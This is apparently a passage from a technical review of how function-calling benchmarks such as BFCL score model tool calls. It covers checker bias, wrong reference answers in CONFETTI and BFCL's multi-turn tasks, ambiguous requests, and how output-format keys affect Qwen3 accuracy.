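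Developers also use BFCL's format for other data. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a documentation page for evaluation software, describes BFCL's file layout in its instructions for custom datasets. The reference answers go in a separate directory named `possible_answer`. A developer can follow this layout exactly and still list only one answer for each parameter.

Converted datasets often list only one accepted value for each argument. An xLAM item consists of a request, tool definitions and the correct calls, so a simple conversion puts each recorded value in a list of one. In BFCL's format, `page → [0]` means that the model must write 0, but in the original dataset the value may have meant only that 0 is the right page.

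With suitable annotations, the original checker could have accepted all seven of the paper's examples. The table shows the changes to the data that the port's code would require:

| Failing call or argument | Change to the data |
|---|---|
| `search_books` | list both orders of the keywords |
| `top_players_by_matchmaking` | add an empty string to the values for `page` |
| birthdate | list the timestamp with and without `Z` |
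| date | list "15 June" as well as "15th June" |
| `sync_salesforce_data` | rename "object" to "dict" and put the value of each top-level key in a list |
| `find_common_elements` | add the outer list |
| `calculate_gpa` | rename "object" to "dict", put each course and grade in a list, and add the model's order as an alternative |

### How much of the fault lies in the checker

Some of these changes need no judgement about what counts as a correct answer. A short script could rename the types, add the missing brackets, and allow a parameter to be omitted wherever the reference value equals the documented default. Those faults come mostly from pairing the checker with data that lack the annotations it needs. Agarwal and colleagues call the checker significantly biased on every outside benchmark they tested, which is a fair description of their results, but those results come from the checker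 and their conversion together.

The checker is more at fault when correct calls are rejected over array order or strings. Nobody can list every order of a ten-element array, and a person who writes "15th June" in a reference won't think of every other way to write the date. The code scales to thousands of functions, as Patil and colleagues intended, but these rules require someone to supply the acceptable variants for every new dataset, and that work grows with the number of items.

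The scoring software also mishandles unknown type names, regardless of the dataset. When the checker encounters a type it doesn't recognize, it can't determine whether the model's answer is correct, but the software marks the answer wrong. If it had stopped the run instead, whoever converted the data would have found the problem at the first such item and could have renamed the type in minutes.

### Which datasets trigger which faults

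The paper counts disputed rejections by dataset but not by fault, and its examples don't name their datasets, so readers have to infer any link between a dataset and a fault. xLAM and Glaive account for 96% of the 79,446 answers that only the repaired checker accepted, so their rejections are the most important to explain.

A fault can explain xLAM's 80% rejection rate only if most calls trigger it. Reordered arrays and missing time-zone marks are unlikely to be that common. Type names outside the table and defaults written into the references are more likely causes, because one affected parameter would be enough to get a call rejected. Missing outer lists could cause further rejections wherever a function takes an array. Agarwal and colleagues value xLAM for the diversity of its schemas, but more varied schemas are also more likely to include something the checker can't handle.

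Glaive's 83,814 records contain only 28,817 distinct conversation texts, an average of nearly three records per text. If a common function has one unrecognised type in its schema, the checker can reject hundreds of nearly identical calls for the same reason. The 37,277 disputed rejections on Glaive may therefore come from a much smaller number of problems in the schemas and references.

The researchers also cleaned Glaive's references, and one step may have made BFCL's checker reject a few correct calls. They removed optional parameters whose recorded value was an empty string, because they expected these to cause false failures. In the port's code, a reference of `[""]` accepts a call that either omits the parameter or passes an empty string. Once the parameter is removed from the reference, the checker rejects a call that passes an empty string, because it treats the parameter as unexpected.

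Hermes and Glaive overlap mostly in their conversations. About a quarter of Glaive's records repeat the text of a conversation in the part of Hermes that the researchers used for training, but only 1.3% share both the opening request and the tool names with one of those records. Repeated text can contain the same problems with dates and wording, while unrecognised types and undeclared defaults come from the tool definitions and their references. This may be one reason the rejection rate is lower on Hermes than on Glaive.

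CONFETTI's score of exactly zero is more likely to come from a mismatch in the format of its records than from the five triggers. Its human-written conversations involve many dates, times and free-text messages, which should make string matching a frequent problem, but that can't explain a zero, because all 269 answers the repaired checker accepted would have to contain at least one trigger. Agarwal and colleagues left BFCL's own multi-turn items out of the comparison because the original checker doesn't run on records that split a conversation into turns. CONFETTI's records are also split into turns, and the researchers rearranged them into a nested-list format for their own software. Glaive and Hermes contain split conversations too and score well above zero, so the nested lists are the more likely cause.

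The checker's error labels would give a rough count for each fault. The port has separate labels for string mismatches and omitted optional parameters, but reordered arrays and missing outer lists share a label. It also stops at the first error in a call and checks for omitted optional parameters last, so a call with both an unknown type and an omitted optional parameter would count only towards the type problem. Adding each repair separately to the original checker and rescoring the saved answers would show how many rejections that repair removes on its own.

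## When two different tool calls should count as the same answer

The repaired checker accepts 79,446 answers that BFCL's checker rejects. That is an improvement only if those answers are right, and people can disagree about whether an answer that differs from the reference is right. They may be applying different standards of sameness:

- Same text: the two calls are identical, apart from details such as spacing.
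- Same effect: running either call from the same starting point returns the same result and leaves the software in the same state. For a function F, this means F(a, s) = F(b, s) for calls a and b and every starting state s.
- Same service to the user: both calls do what the user asked.

Identical calls normally have the same effect, and calls with the same effect serve the user equally well. But calls can also have the same effect when their text differs, as when one omits `page` and the other sets it to its default, `page=0`. Calls with different effects can also serve the user equally well. If a user asks for any flight to Boston before noon, booking the 8:00 flight and booking the 9:30 flight both do what the user asked.

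AST matching applies a loose form of the first standard, and running the calls would test the second. Some LLM judges combine standards. The judge in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) checks whether two calls name the same tool, whether their values mean the same thing (such as "NYC" and "New York"), and whether they would produce the same result for the user's query. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing function-calling errors, has a narrower rule. Its judge may use the request to interpret the reference but not to override it, so if the reference books the 8:00 flight, a call that books the 9:30 flight fails.

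### Eight hard cases

The table below applies the same-effect standard to eight pairs of answers. The last column gives the verdict that follows from the repaired checker's rules as Agarwal and colleagues describe them. The examples with route stops, an appointment and 16 June are hypothetical.

| Reference | Model's answer | Same effect? | Repaired checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Illinois" | "IL" | depends on the function | rejects |
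| keywords "mystery", "haunted house" | same keywords, reversed | almost certainly | accepts |
| stops Lyon, Geneva, Turin | stops Turin, Lyon, Geneva | no | accepts |
| `limit=50, page=0` | `limit=50` | yes, if the documentation is accurate | accepts |
| sales tax for Chicago, Sacramento, Portland | same three calls in another order | yes | accepts |
| `cd`, then `cat` | `cat`, then `cd` | no | rejects if order-sensitive |
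| `2026-05-15T09:00:00Z` | same time without `Z` | only if the function assumes UTC | accepts |
| "16 June" | "15 June" | no | probably accepts |

A tax function that looks up states by two-letter code would accept "IL" but fail on "Illinois", while a function that sends the text to a map service would accept either. Agarwal and colleagues write that a correct evaluator must accept both, but their rules seem to count them as different answers. Normalising case and punctuation doesn't turn "IL" into "Illinois", and the similarity fallback applies only if the reference contains a space.

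Order matters for route stops but not for search keywords. A person can tell this from the parameter names, but the schema gives both the type "array". The repaired checker ignores order in every flat array, so it would also accept a swapped latitude and longitude. BFCL's checker has the opposite problem because it requires the order to match in every array. Marking each array parameter in the schema as ordered or unordered could fix both checkers, and would take one mark per parameter instead of a list of every acceptable order.

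Omitting a default is safe if the function behaves as documented. Writing out a default that the reference omits, such as `page=0`, is just as harmless, but Agarwal and colleagues describe a repair only for the omission. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how judges verify tool-call arguments, uses similarly narrow definitions to trace where a value came from. A value counts as a default if it equals the schema's default or a "don't care" value named in the parameter's description. It differs from its source only in format if the two match after a single change, such as ignoring case and extra spaces, or reading both as the same date, number or boolean. By that test, "15 June" matches "15th June", but "IL" does not match "Illinois".

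The order of two calls doesn't matter if either order returns the same results and leaves the same final state. The three tax calculations meet this condition because none of them changes anything, and *UniACE* also ignores order in its judge prompt for BFCL's parallel calls. Order does matter when `cd` changes the current folder and `cat` then prints a file from it, because reversing them prints a different file or an error. Agarwal and colleagues have an order-sensitive variant of their checker for such sequences.

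Agarwal and colleagues also say that a timestamp with a final `Z` and the same timestamp without it denote the same instant. That is true only if the function treats unmarked times as UTC. If a calendar in Chicago treats them as local, it would put an unmarked 9:00 a.m. appointment at 9:00 a.m. and the marked one at 4:00 a.m. Elsewhere, they correct a CONFETTI reference that booked a 4:20 PM Eastern appointment at the wrong UTC time, so they do count such mistakes as errors.

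### Wrong calls the repaired checker may accept

The date in the last row depends on the similarity fallback. DistilBERT turns each string into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the checker computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, and the checker accepts 0.85 or more. A high score means that the strings have similar wording and typical contexts, not that a function would treat them alike. "15 June" and "16 June" differ by only one digit, and models such as DistilBERT tend to give high scores to almost any two short phrases unless trained to compare sentences. The two dates would therefore probably pass. Raising the threshold might not help, because a harmless variant such as "15th June" could score lower against "15 June" than "16 June" does.

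The fallback never applies to numbers, booleans or single-word reference answers, so "Sell" still fails against "Buy", and 1,500 against 150. But it could accept errors in longer strings that contain an important detail, such as a street address or an instruction to turn the heating on. Skipping the fallback whenever the digits differ would catch wrong dates and house numbers, but not "on" changed to "off".

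To label answers for training their router, Agarwal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its "AST-match score" was at least 0.75, which they describe as the threshold in BFCL's third version. This threshold is hard to assess because they never explain how to compute the score, and the single-turn checker in Llama Stack's port of that version returns only right or wrong.

If the score can only be 0 or 1, the threshold has no effect. If it is the share of arguments that match, it lets serious mistakes through. One of the paper's opening examples is an order for 150 shares:

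`place_order(order_type="Buy", symbol="OMEG", price=457.23, amount=150)`

Agarwal and colleagues use the same call with "Sell" to show how one wrong value can make it do the opposite of what the user wants. Three of that call's four arguments are correct, so it would score exactly 0.75 and pass.

The score is probably either 0 or 1, because a table caption in an early version of the paper mentions a "binary AST score" and the revised version requires tool calls to be fully correct. The answer also matters for the comparison of the two checkers, which evidently uses the same definition of correct as the router experiments, since GPT-5.3-chat's accuracy on Glaive is 88.46% in both.

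Agarwal and colleagues validated the repaired checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and an LLM judge, but they report no error rate for it. They list false positives only for BFCL's checker. The LLM judge is also weak evidence. They had decided against replacing AST matching with a judge partly because it often accepted calls with subtly wrong parameter values, so a judge could easily miss the same mistakes in the repaired checker's verdicts.

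Reviewers could check by hand 300 randomly chosen answers that only the repaired checker accepts. If they found no mistakes, the rate of wrong acceptances among such answers would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Researchers could also take correct calls, move a date by a day or swap two route stops, and count how many of the altered calls still pass. This second test would need little human labelling and would show which rule is too loose.

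### BFCL with reworded requests

The low rate of false rejections on BFCL's own items, about 3% for GPT-5.3-chat, may depend on the exact wording of the requests.

In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) of IBM Research used Llama 3.1-70B to reword the requests in 200 single-turn BFCL items without changing their meaning. They then ran nine models on both versions and scored the answers with AST matching. In a separate test, they kept the original wording but added related functions that a model might confuse with the right one, which raised the average number of functions per item from 2.7 to 5.6.

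| Model | Original | Reworded | Drop from rewording (pp) | Drop from added functions (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Granite 3.1-8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 | 5.5 |
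| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 | 2.0 |

Rewording lowers scores by about 8% to 19% of their original values. The Claude 3.5 Haiku row may contain an error. Its scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's, and the paper gives its relative drop as 11%, but the drop calculated from those scores is 17%.

Rewording the requests lowered the models' accuracy by about 14 points on average, while adding functions lowered it by fewer than 4. Choosing between similar functions ought to be harder than understanding a paraphrase, so the larger drop from rewording suggests a problem with the scoring. In one example that supports this, the original request is for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the accepted answers are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The reworded request has "Miami,FL", so models wrote "Miami, FL", which isn't on the list. The list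 is also too loose, because "FL" would pass even though it names the whole state.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70–90% of the errors on reworded requests were mismatched argument values, and concluded that the evaluation method caused most of the failures. They don't report how many of those values were acceptable and how many were real mistakes, so 70–90% is a rough upper limit on the share of errors that were acceptable answers. Llama 3.1-70B failed 35 of the 200 reworded requests, up from 7 of the originals. If the range applies to this model, about 25 to 31 of its 35 failures were mismatched values, some of which may have been acceptable.

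Part of the 14-point drop may come from rewordings that changed the meaning. One of the researchers read 50 rewordings and found none that did, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of the full set could still have this fault. That would account for at most 6 points of the drop.

A benchmark's makers can therefore choose good alternative answers for one wording of a request and still miss the natural answers to another. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest semantic similarity as a remedy but leave testing it to future work. The repaired checker's fallback would probably accept "Miami, FL" for "Miami, Florida", but it might also accept "Miami, OK", a town in Oklahoma.

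### A hand check of strict rejections

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured what the IBM study left open, though on different data. It tests when AI agents should act and when they should ask the user first. Its strict rule accepts a call only if every argument exactly matches the intended action, and it accepted 656 of 1,133 calls (58%).

Two reviewers from Pochampally's lab judged whether 100 accepted and 100 rejected calls did materially the same thing as the intended action, without seeing which ones the rule had accepted. Both found all 100 accepted calls equivalent. Of the rejected calls, one reviewer found 88 equivalent and the other found 92, or 87% and 91% after weighting the sample to represent all the calls. The strict rule's false rejection rate, r in the earlier formula, was therefore about 39%, and it accepted no wrong calls in the sample.

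Pochampally then wrote a more tolerant rule that standardises spacing, the way single values are written, and documented calendar and cache formats, but rejects paraphrased text and changed values. The rule accepted 88% of all calls and cut r to 5–7%. Both reviewers had judged every call it accepted in the sample to be equivalent. Most of the benefit of tolerance therefore didn't require a similarity model. The result is somewhat optimistic, because Pochampally designed the rule after seeing the reviewers' labels and hasn't yet tested it on a fresh sample. The calls also come from only 29 short scenarios with simulated tools.

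Six of the rejected calls did something narrower or safer than the intended action, and both reviewers judged all six to be safer but not equivalent. A user might well be happy with such a call, so it could meet the same-service standard but fail the same-effect one.

### Strict or tolerant matching

Strict matching has a practical justification because real software can be strict too. A function that expects `2026-06-15` may reject "15 June", so a model that ignores the required format would also fail in real use. But the reference call is poor evidence of what a function accepts, especially if nobody has run that call. In the example from Agarwal and colleagues, the reference value is "15th June", which a date parser may well be less likely to accept than the model's "15 June". If a function needs a particular format, its schema can specify it, and the checker can compare the model's value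 with the schema.

A second argument is that wrongly accepting a call can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. An order for 1,500 shares instead of 150 commits the user to ten times as much money and may be impossible to undo. If a false acceptance does k times as much harm as a false rejection, accepting a group of variants is worthwhile only if more than k/(k + 1) of them are correct. At k = 9, the threshold is 90%. The reviewers judged close to that share of Pochampally's strict rejections equivalent, so accepting them all would do about as much harm as rejecting them all.

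Whether to accept a variant depends on its kind. An automatic classification attributed 79 of the sampled rejections to representation alone, and both reviewers judged 78 of those calls equivalent. Accepting that group does less harm than rejecting it unless a false acceptance is at least about 78 times as harmful as a false rejection. None of the six narrower or safer calls was equivalent, so accepting them as the same answer has no benefit. The risk of a wrong amount is therefore a good reason to compare numbers exactly, but it doesn't justify rejecting a date because it is written differently.

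Supporters of strict matching can also point out that fixed rules give the same verdict every time and that anyone can read them. This is a fair objection to LLM judges, which Agarwal and colleagues found both non-deterministic and unreliable. It is a weak objection to a tolerant rule like Pochampally's, which is as repeatable as exact matching. An embedding threshold is repeatable if everyone uses the same copy of the model, but nobody can tell from the code which pairs of strings will pass.

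The argument for tolerance is that a benchmark should measure whether a model chooses the right function and values. Strict matching also requires the model to write those values as the annotator did, and that requirement caused most of the failures in DelegationBench. The usual worry is that tolerance has no obvious limit, so a judge that accepts any reasonable-looking call may also accept the wrong flight. *PluginEval*'s rule sets a limit by keeping the reference as the only standard, but it also rejects other flights that would have suited the user.

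For most arguments, the type of value indicates how much variation a checker can safely accept. It can compare amounts and account numbers exactly, parse dates before comparing them, and ignore the order of a list only where the schema specifies that order is irrelevant. Free text is harder to judge, even for people. Three of the six calls on which Pochampally's reviewers disagreed were rewritten profile biographies.

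## Wrong reference answers, ambiguous requests and unexpected output formats

Tolerant matching can't help when the reference answer is wrong or when the request leaves out a detail that the reference depends on. It also can't help if the model puts a correct call in a format that the scoring software doesn't read.

A developer can tell these faults from checker bias, and from each other, by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the verdict changes:

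| Suspected fault | What to change | What to keep | New model output needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker bias | the checker | output and reference | no |
| Wrong reference | the reference | output and checker | no |
| Ambiguous request | the request, by adding the missing detail | model, reference and checker | yes |
| Unexpected format | the packaging of the call | function, values, reference and checker | no |

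The people who write the new reference must not have seen the model's answer, because they may copy it. If two people each write the call from the request and schema alone, and their calls match each other but not the reference, the reference is probably wrong. The request is probably ambiguous if their calls differ in a value.

To test for ambiguity, the developer should run the old and new wordings several times each, because a model's answers vary by chance. An item can also have two faults, so fixing one may not change the checker's verdict.

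### Wrong references in CONFETTI

Agarwal and colleagues noticed wrong references in CONFETTI while reading early results, so they reviewed all 506 entries with help from GPT-5. They gave GPT-5 each entry's conversation, function definitions and reference, and had it assess whether the reference was the right next call and suggest a correction if not. A person then accepted the suggestion, declined it, or set the entry aside to edit by hand. A second round rechecked the entries that had been set aside. Over the two rounds, they corrected 71 references, or 14% of the dataset.

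The paper sorts the errors into six categories. The counts below come from an earlier version, which had 69 corrections. The revised version adds two, both in the last three categories.

| Error in the reference | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | 14 | The user asks what their insurance covers, but the reference looks up general policy information. |
| Wrong value | 21 | The user asks for their savings balance, but the reference has the number of their checking account. |
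| Wrong text | 7 | The user says "white elephant RSVP", but the email subject in the reference is "Secret Santa RSVP". |
| Wrong format | 16 | The function takes dates as YYYY-MM-DD, but the reference has `2024-04-09T24:00:00Z`. |
| Wrong date or time | 5 | The user wants 4:20 PM Eastern, but the reference books 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20. |
| Wrong step | 6 | The assistant has worked out the distances to JFK and Newark airports but not LaGuardia, and the reference searches for flights to LaGuardia anyway. |

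The true number of errors is probably higher than 71, because no person checked the entries that GPT-5 marked correct. The reviewer also saw GPT-5's suggestion before deciding, which could have biased the references towards answers that GPT models tend to give. Six of the eight models that Agarwal and colleagues tested are from the GPT-5 series, but there is no sign that this helped them. Qwen-3.5-9B does best on the 52 CONFETTI test items, with 25 right against 20 for GPT-5.3-chat.

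All eight models fail on 17 of those 52 items, even with the corrected references. Some of the 17 may simply be hard, but they are also the first place to look for errors that the review missed.

### Why no checker can repair a wrong reference

In the savings example, a model that passes the savings account number is right, and the reference, which has the checking account number, is wrong. If another user asks for their checking balance, the same reference is correct, and the model is wrong if it passes the savings number again.

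A checker that compares the call with the reference receives the same call, reference and schema in both cases, so it gives the same verdict. But it should accept the call from the first conversation and reject the one from the second. Making the checker more tolerant or stricter only changes which call it gets wrong.

An LLM judge that is also given the request could detect the difference. But it would then be checking the call against its own answer instead of the reference, so its verdict would be only as reliable as that answer.

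Models also get credit for wrong calls that match a wrong reference. If the reference looks up the checking account when the user asks about savings, a model that makes the same mistake passes the item. If the references were wrong on 14% of items, a model that made no mistakes would score 86%, and one that repeated all the annotators' mistakes but made no others would score 100%.

Some of the 16 format errors, such as wrong capitalization and trailing spaces, do no harm if the checker ignores them. Correcting the reference and loosening the checker have the same effect on the score for these entries, but only correcting the reference fixes the wrong account number.

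Comparing BFCL's checker with the repaired one doesn't reveal this kind of fault, because both would reject the savings number.

### Requests with a missing year

Agarwal and colleagues changed the conversation in 86 entries, 85 of which had an incomplete date. In one, the user asks to "fly on the 25th of December" and the reference answer has 2023-12-25, though nothing in the conversation points to 2023. A model fails if it books the flight for another year or asks the user which year they mean. The researchers added "2023" to the user's message. The remaining entry needed a location, so they added "in California".

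Nineteen entries needed both a new reference and a clearer request, so 71 + 86 − 19 = 138 entries changed, or 27% of the dataset. The 11 models in CONFETTI's paper answered the original version, so their scores include the effects of wrong references and unclear requests.

A checker that ignored the year would accept answers to these items, but it would also accept a flight booked a year late when the user had named the year. A reference answer could list several acceptable years, as BFCL's format allows, but it couldn't accept a response that asks the user which year they meant.

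The missing year may also affect some models more than others. A model whose training data ends in 2023 may be more likely to guess 2023 than one trained later. If so, the original items favour older models for a reason unrelated to function calling.

Adding the year makes the reference answer fair, but the item then can't test whether a model asks for missing information. Testing that requires a benchmark that accepts a question as a correct answer, such as DelegationBench.

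### An audit of BFCL's multi-turn tasks

BFCL has reference errors of its own. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EigenData*, used a team of language-model agents to audit 200 multi-turn entries from BFCL's third version. The agents found faults in 143 of them (71.5%):

| Location of the fault | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function schema | 39 | The schema says that a ticket's ID is an integer, but the stored ID is the string "ticket_001". |
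| Function code | 91 | Setting a car's headlights to "auto" turns them off. |
| Reference or scoring | 82 | The reference posts a text that differs from what the sorting function returns. |

The counts add up to 212 because many entries have more than one fault.

In the sorting example, the reference answer is wrong. The user asks the model to share a sorted file on social media. The file has a single line, "Initial report content Unsorted data More unsorted data". The function sorts by line, so it returns the text unchanged, and a model that posts this result is marked wrong. The reference answer has "Initial report content More unsorted data Unsorted data". Chen, Qi and colleagues describe this as sorting by word, but it puts three phrases in alphabetical order. Whoever wrote the item probably thought each phrase was on its own line.

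A schema can be wrong even when the reference answer works, as in the ticket example. The schema specifies an integer ID, but the reference passes the string "ticket_001", which matches the stored ID. A model that follows the schema and passes an integer can't close the ticket, so it fails.

Some of the 82 entries in the last row have a correct reference but show checker bias because the scoring is too strict, such as a rule that accepts a tyre pressure of 32 but not 32.0. Chen, Qi and colleagues don't count these separately, so the audit shows only that wrong references affect at most 41% of the audited entries. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) puts annotation errors and exact-match rules in separate categories, which makes it easier to tell which repair an item needs.

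The 71.5% figure is also a poor guide to how many verdicts are wrong, because an entry counts as faulty even if the fault would affect few models. In the headlight example, the user asks to "flip on the headlights", so most models would choose "on" and the bug in "auto" would not affect them. A model that chose "auto" should arguably fail anyway.

Leaderboard scores suggest that many flagged entries are still passable. GLM-4.6 scored 68% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. If it did equally well on these 200 entries, it passed 136 of them. Only 57 entries had no flagged fault, so at least 79 of the entries it passed had a flagged fault.

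Chen, Qi and colleagues repaired the entries and asked human annotators to judge five models in the repaired environment. The annotators passed 26 of GPT-5.2's 40 attempts (65%), while the model scored 28.12% on the original multi-turn tasks. Most of that difference can't be credited to the repairs, because the annotators wrote new tasks with a language model's help and judged the results without a reference. On the 200 repaired entries, GPT-5.2 scored only 32.5% on the strictest measure, which combines three automatic checks.

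### Correct calls under the wrong key

A model can fail an item because of its output format alone, even when the request is clear, the reference answer is correct, and the model chooses the right function and values. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, came across this while studying "skills", instructions that developers distil from successful outputs and add to a model's prompt. They wanted to know whether a skill teaches a model to make better calls or just to write calls in the format the scorer requires.

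They tested eight Qwen3 models on 300 BFCL items and had them write calls as JSON, a common text format for structured data. In the expected format, the die call from the start would be:

`{"name": "calc_binomial_probability", "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}`

Some models wrote `"function_name"` instead of `"name"`. The scorer marked those calls wrong even when the function and all its arguments were right.

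To measure the effect, Chen, Chen and Kong renamed the keys in the saved outputs and scored them again with the same checker:

canonicalized accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[ AST(φ(ŷᵢ), yᵢ) = 1 ]

Here ŷᵢ is the model's output for item i, yᵢ is the reference, and φ is the renaming step. The bracket equals 1 if the checker accepts the renamed output and 0 otherwise. The renaming step only changes "function" and "function_name" to "name", and "parameters" and "params" to "arguments". It doesn't add a missing function name, correct a wrong one or fill in an omitted argument.

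The same step splits the effect of a skill into two parts. If Δ_std is the change in ordinary accuracy when the developer adds the skill, and Δ_can is the change in canonicalized accuracy, then

Δ_std = (Δ_std − Δ_can) + Δ_can

The part in brackets is alias-sensitive, meaning it comes from the choice of key. The last term is alias-robust because it remains after the renaming.

The paper's error counts show how this works for two of the models, with a skill distilled from the outputs of the largest Qwen3 model:

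| Model and prompt | Right as written | Wrong only because of the key | Ordinary accuracy | Canonicalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no skill | 174 | 29 | 58.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, skill | 208 | 6 | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, no skill | 193 | 40 | 64.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, skill | 158 | 72 | 52.7% | 76.7% |

The skill seems to lower Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 11.7 points, but the loss is only 1.0 point after the renaming, so the other 10.7 points are alias-sensitive. Of the 48 items the model got right without the skill and wrong with it, 35 were scored as right after the renaming. For Qwen3-8B, about two thirds of the apparent 11.3-point gain came from using the expected key more often.

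The two parts can have opposite signs. A prompt that described the expected JSON format raised Qwen3-4B's ordinary accuracy by 20.3 points but lowered its canonicalized accuracy by 9.0 points. The model used the right key in more of its calls, even though fewer calls had the right content. Someone who saw only the ordinary score would have concluded that the prompt helped the model choose functions and arguments.

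### What the renaming leaves unexplained

Renaming the keys recovers only some of the lost accuracy. Across the eight models and four added prompts, ordinary accuracy fell by at least 3 points in 15 of the 32 combinations. Renaming brought only three of those losses below 3 points, all on Qwen3-14B. When Qwen3-4B used the skill from the largest model, renaming reduced its loss from 16.7 points to 11.0. Qwen3-32B lost 17.0 points with the JSON prompt whether or not the keys were renamed.

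The remaining losses can include both real mistakes and format problems that the renaming doesn't cover. On one item about compound interest, Qwen3-8B wrote the right arguments but left out the function name and the outer layer of JSON. A program that had offered the model only one function could infer the missing name, but the renaming step doesn't, so the item is still marked wrong. The alias-robust part of a change is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a model chooses functions and arguments.

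Two checkers can still disagree after the output format is fixed, because their rules differ. Chen, Chen and Kong mostly used a local scorer, and compared it with BFCL's AST checker after renaming the keys. The two scores differed by at most 1.7 points on the main Qwen results, but BFCL's checker scored Llama-3.1-70B's outputs 7.3 to 20.3 points lower because it was stricter about types and values. Whether those extra rejections are fair depends on the calls.

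### Telling the model which format to use

A simpler experiment is to tell the model what the scorer expects. Chen, Chen and Kong wrote a format-only prompt that asks for a JSON object with the keys "name" and "arguments", and gives no advice on choosing functions or values. They compared it with the skill on three families of models:

| Model | No added prompt | Skill | Format-only prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
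| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 69.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.3% | 23.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.3% | 22.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.3% | 22.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.7% | 28.3% | 64.3% |

The format-only prompt beats the skill in every row. Llama-3.1-70B gains the most, 65.0 points, which moves it from 23 points behind the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to 25 points ahead. Without the prompt, only 1% of its outputs used the key "name". When the scorer accepts the alternative keys, the gain drops to 5.7 points, so almost all of it came from using the expected key.

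Qwen3-32B is the exception, because the format-only prompt lowers its score by 8.0 points. The model already used "name" in 89% of its outputs, so it had little to gain. The prompt's wording may have lowered its score by asking for one object with "exactly two top-level keys", which could discourage a model from writing several calls when the request needs them. A format-only prompt is a useful control, but it may also change how many calls a model writes.

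API-Bank, another function-calling benchmark, provides a cleaner test. It expects calls in the form `[ApiName(params)]`. When Chen, Chen and Kong told the Qwen3 models to use BFCL's JSON format instead, the models' average score fell from 50.2% to 7.5%. They then used a fixed program to convert the same outputs to API-Bank's format, and the score rose to 51.0%. The JSON instruction had barely changed the quality of the calls, and the format alone accounted for the 43.5-point difference.

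Instructions can also improve the calls themselves. On API-Bank items scored in the benchmark's own format, a reminder of the format raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 51.3% to 52.9%. General advice on making calls raised it to 70.0%, and a skill distilled from API-Bank outputs did hardly better, at 70.3%. Since the reminder helped so little, most of the larger gains can't come from learning the format.

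The same problem occurs outside function calling. On 300 items from Spider, a benchmark in which models write database queries in SQL, Qwen3-8B scored 66.3% when the software extracted the query from any surrounding text and 5.0% when the output had to contain nothing but the query. With prompts that asked for nothing but SQL, the stricter score rose to between 64.7% and 67.0%.

### Whether format should count

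The practical argument for strict matching also applies to format. A program that looks for `"name"` can't run a call that uses `"function_name"` instead, and a developer choosing a model for that program would want to know how often each model does this.

But a model can't be expected to follow a format that the prompt doesn't describe. Llama-3.1-70B's original 22.3% mostly reflects the missing instruction. A developer could fix this with a few sentences in the prompt, but fixing a model that often chooses the wrong function would take much more work.

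The strict score can be lower for a model that follows instructions than for one that ignores them. Chen, Chen and Kong added one sentence that told models to use the key "function", which the scorer rejects. Ordinary accuracy fell by 41.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 39.7 for Qwen3-8B and 48.3 for Qwen3-14B.

Chen, Chen and Kong call format compliance a "useful engineering capability" but treat it as separate from choosing functions and arguments. They recommend reporting canonicalized accuracy alongside the ordinary score and including a format-only prompt for comparison. Reporting both scores is more informative than leaving format errors out, because a developer can see from the difference how much accuracy a better prompt or a small conversion program could recover. If the prompt states the format clearly and the model still doesn't follow it, the ordinary score correctly counts this as the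 model's error.

Wrong keys are mainly a risk for people who write their own prompts and scoring software. When Chen, Chen and Kong used BFCL's official prompt, which specifies the output format, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored close to the maximum on a 300-item subset, and the skill did not reliably improve their scores. Wrong keys also can't explain GPT-5.3-chat's 17.35% on xLAM, because that model answered through its native function-calling interface.

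## Checkers that inspect the resulting state or ask a language model

AST matching can reject a correct call because of how the model wrote it. A state-based checker compares what the calls did, and an LLM judge can weigh a call against the user's request. Both accept many harmless variants that AST matching rejects, but they make mistakes of their own. In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published an audit of 496 verdicts from four benchmarks that rely largely on these two methods. Expert reviewers disagreed with 92 of the verdicts, or 18.5%.

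### Comparing results instead of text

A checker that runs an answer can accept queries that an exact text comparison would reject. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had language models turn 20 plain-English requests, such as listing the public methods in a class, into queries for Joern, a program that searches source code. Qwen 2.5 72B attempted each request three times. Its query was identical to the reference in 26.7% of the 60 attempts and returned the same results as the reference in 43.3%.

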